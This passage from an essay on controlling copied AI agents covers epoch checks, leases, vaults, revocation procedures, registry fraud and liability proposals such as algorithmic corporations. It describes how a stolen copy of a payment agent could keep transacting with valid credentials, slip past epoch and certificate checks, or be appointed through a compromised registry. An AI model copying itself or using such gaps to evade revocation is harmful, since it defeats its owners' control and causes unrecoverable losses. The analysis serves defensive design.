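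A later study moved agents from Codex to a system called Muse and back. All six ordinary round trips, including a trial run, and all five comparison runs without a move succeeded at the first attempt. In another case, the researchers killed the Muse program after it received a request but before it replied. A replacement finished the task once, and the software rejected a late reply addressed to the killed program. Across the six round trips and this case, all 14 servers or installations that had handed over an agent refused to continue running it.

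The tasks were simple arithmetic, and a person passed the messages to and from Muse. None of the tests interrupted an outside action, such as a payment, halfway through. The tests are good evidence that the old installation stays blocked when everyone follows the procedure.

One mistake by an operator could still leave two agents running. If a move seems to fail, the operator can unblock the old server after confirming that the new one is not active. The software doesn't contact the new server to check. Each installation stores its own epoch, so if the operator is wrong, both can start and both epoch checks will pass.

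### A copy that ignores the procedure

A thief has no reason to follow the procedure, and Zhao and Zhao did not test it against a malicious copy with working credentials. Slack and Telegram, which their agent used, do not check its epoch. Zhao and Zhao suggest revoking the copy's credentials, having the outside service enforce the epoch, or having an independent authority decide which copy may act.

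Suppose the bank enforces the epoch. The company signs a permission for its agent with the number 8, and the bank stores the highest number it has seen:

accept a request only if its epoch ≥ the highest epoch the bank has seen

At noon, B gets a copy of the permission, so both systems have epoch 8 and the bank accepts both. If the company then issues a permission with epoch 9 to only one system, the bank will refuse the other as soon as it learns of epoch 9. B can't change the epoch in its own permission, as it could change a signature counter, because the company has to sign the permission. The bank can use the epoch to tell a later appointment from an earlier one, but not to tell the current holder from a copy of that holder.

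The bank also has to learn the new number in time. If it learns of epoch 9 only when A next sends a request, B can keep paying under epoch 8 until then. Otsuka and colleagues describe a protocol, CAEP, that avoids this delay by having the company or its identity provider notify every subscribed service as soon as it withdraws a credential.

A lease is a permission that expires unless the authority renews it, so it limits the damage even when no notice arrives. If a lease lasts time L and the company stops renewing it at a random moment, a copy can keep using it for up to L, and for L/2 on average. B would have half an hour on average with a one-hour lease, and five minutes with a ten-minute lease. But shorter leases also make A more likely to stop working during a registry outage, because A stops if the outage outlasts the time left on its lease.

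The company could instead keep the bank credential in a vault, a separate service that makes calls on the agent's behalf. The agent holds only a reference to the credential. Otsuka and colleagues say stealing the reference gives a thief nothing usable, but that is true only if the vault can recognise who is presenting it. If A logs in to the vault with a key from its own files, B has the same key and can also log in and ask the vault to pay.

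### Revoking one of two copies

At 12:05 neither system should decide which of them loses access. Each has the memories of the payment agent and could sincerely report the other as an impostor. If the bank accepted a revocation signed with A's key, B could use the same key to revoke A's access. The contract between the company and the bank should therefore name the people who may revoke an appointment, and those people need a key that was never part of A's state.

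Those people need evidence from outside A and B. They can look for an order to make a backup, find out who was logged in to the first server at noon, and check who pays for the second. They don't have to work out which system is the original, because it matters more which server the company controls and whether anyone has tampered with the agent's memory or instructions. If an intruder altered A before copying it, both copies contain the alteration, and the company should appoint neither.

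Suppose the company finds that it made no backup and that A's files are sound. It could proceed as follows:

1. At 12:10, it tells the bank to suspend the key that A and B share. Both lose access.
2. An engineer creates a new key in the security chip of the first server, and gives the public half to the company directly.
3. At 12:20, the company signs a permission for the new key with epoch 9, and sends it to the bank.
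4. The bank refuses all later requests under epoch 8. It then gives the company a list of payments made since noon, and the company compares them with its invoices.

B could use the old key to sign a new key of its own, so the company must not accept a new key just because the old one has signed it. The engineer has to deliver A's new key by another route. The chip then prevents anyone from copying that key out of A's files, although someone who controlled the first server could still make the chip sign.

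Suspending both systems delays genuine payments by ten minutes in this example. That delay is worth accepting if B belongs to a thief, and does little harm if B turns out to be a forgotten backup. Suspension is more disruptive at a company where, say, five agents share a key, because the company has to stop all five to stop B.

In Drake's scheme, the owner disables a device instead of revoking the identity. This works in the payment example if B has its own enrolled device, because the company can disable that device and leave A working. But if B has been signing through A's device, disabling it stops both A and B.

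### When the registrar is wrong

The bank's checks can all succeed and the bank can still pay the wrong copy. Suppose the company chooses A, but a clerk at the registry enters the key of the second server. The bank will refuse A and pay B. The company never appointed B, so the entry is false evidence of its decision. But if the company itself had misread the logs and chosen B, B would be authorised until the company changed its decision. In both cases, a later correction would not recover the payments, so the bank and the company would need a rule about who bears the loss.

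An attacker who controls the registry can appoint B, remove A, or tell one bank that A holds the appointment and another that B does. The registry's signature on each answer will be genuine, so a bank that consults only the registry can't detect the fraud.

Drake divides the work among several organisations, as the domain name system does. Registrars check agents' hardware and issue login tokens, while registry operators keep the main database and ensure that no device supports two identities. Organisations that run their own registries must deposit a copy of their data daily so someone else can take over if they disappear. The deposit protects against lost data, but if an attacker added B yesterday, yesterday's deposit will include B. A company that runs its own registry also acts as its own registrar, so a thief with its administrators' passwords could control the whole process.

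The company can make a false appointment harder by requiring two people with separate keys to approve any change. It can also have the registry wait an hour and send a notice to a second address before a new key takes effect. The wait would give the company time to object to B, but it would also keep A from working for an hour after a real theft. A public list of all appointments that nobody can alter undetected would let the company notice an entry it did not make, as long as somebody there checks the list.

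If a bank stops trusting a registry, it can reject everything the registry issues. That stops B, but also cuts off every honest agent enrolled there. The bank then has to decide for itself whom to trust instead, because it can't settle that by checking a registry's signature.

### Who answers for the payments

Revoking B's access doesn't return money that has already left the account. Someone has to answer for the transfer, and a record of who owns each agent would tie it to a responsible human. Arbel and colleagues call this thin identification, and they count Chan and colleagues' IDs among the schemes that could provide it. The IDs would not provide thick identification, which distinguishes AI agents by their goals so that the law can penalise the agents themselves.

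Some legal scholars think thin identification is enough. Arbel and colleagues quote Jack Balkin, who argues that the key question is how to divide rights and duties among humans when robots or AI systems cause harm. They reply by comparing AI agents to employees. If a shop worker commits a serious crime for private reasons, the law can punish the worker as well as any employer at fault, because the employer could not have watched every action and the worker could have refrained. Owners of AI agents will also be unable to foresee or supervise everything their agents do.

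The reply is weaker for a narrow task such as paying invoices. The company can limit the size of payments, approve each new supplier and review a daily list at little cost, and holding it liable gives it a reason to do so. The case for penalising agents directly is stronger when they work for long periods on open-ended tasks, where checking every decision would cost more than they save.

Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation (A-corp), which humans would own and AIs would run. Like an ordinary company, it could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Each of its acts would have to carry a digital certificate unique to that A-corp, and an act without the certificate would not legally count as the A-corp's. The owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass narrower permissions to other AIs.

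The certificate leads to the registered human owners, which provides thin identification. The argument for thick identification has several steps:

1. AIs need money and computing power to pursue almost any long-term goal.
2. The A-corp owns these resources, and anyone with broad permissions can spend them.
3. An AI manager therefore has a strong reason to share broad permissions only with AIs that have the same goals.
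4. A-corps whose managers choose badly will lose their assets and go out of business.
5. The survivors will each behave like a single agent with consistent goals, so a fine will deter them.

A court would then not need to count copies. If A and B both worked for one A-corp with its permission, their acts would be the acts of one legal person, whether they counted philosophically as one agent or two.

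Lynn LoPucki, another legal scholar, has argued for banning businesses run by algorithms because they would be useful mainly for crime. He also worries that they would move to whichever country regulated them least. Arbel and colleagues answer that governments could make A-corp rules a condition of access to American markets and to computing power. That would affect a business that needs American customers or a large cloud provider, but it would do little to stop a thief from running a stolen agent on his own server.

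The selection they rely on also takes time. An A-corp can do a lot of damage before it goes bankrupt, and a fine does little to deter one that has already lost its assets. Its human owners may then be the only ones who can pay, and Arbel and colleagues would hold them responsible only where they could reasonably have prevented the harm.

The copying at noon is a harder case for the proposal, because a certificate is useful only while its private key is secret. If A managed an A-corp and kept the key in its files, B would have the key too and could sell the A-corp's property at 12:05 with a valid certificate. By the incentive argument, A could safely share its powers with B while their goals were the same, but the thief could give B new instructions within a minute. Investigators who relied on the certificate would then attribute B's sales to the A-corp and trace them to its owners, who had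 never heard of B.
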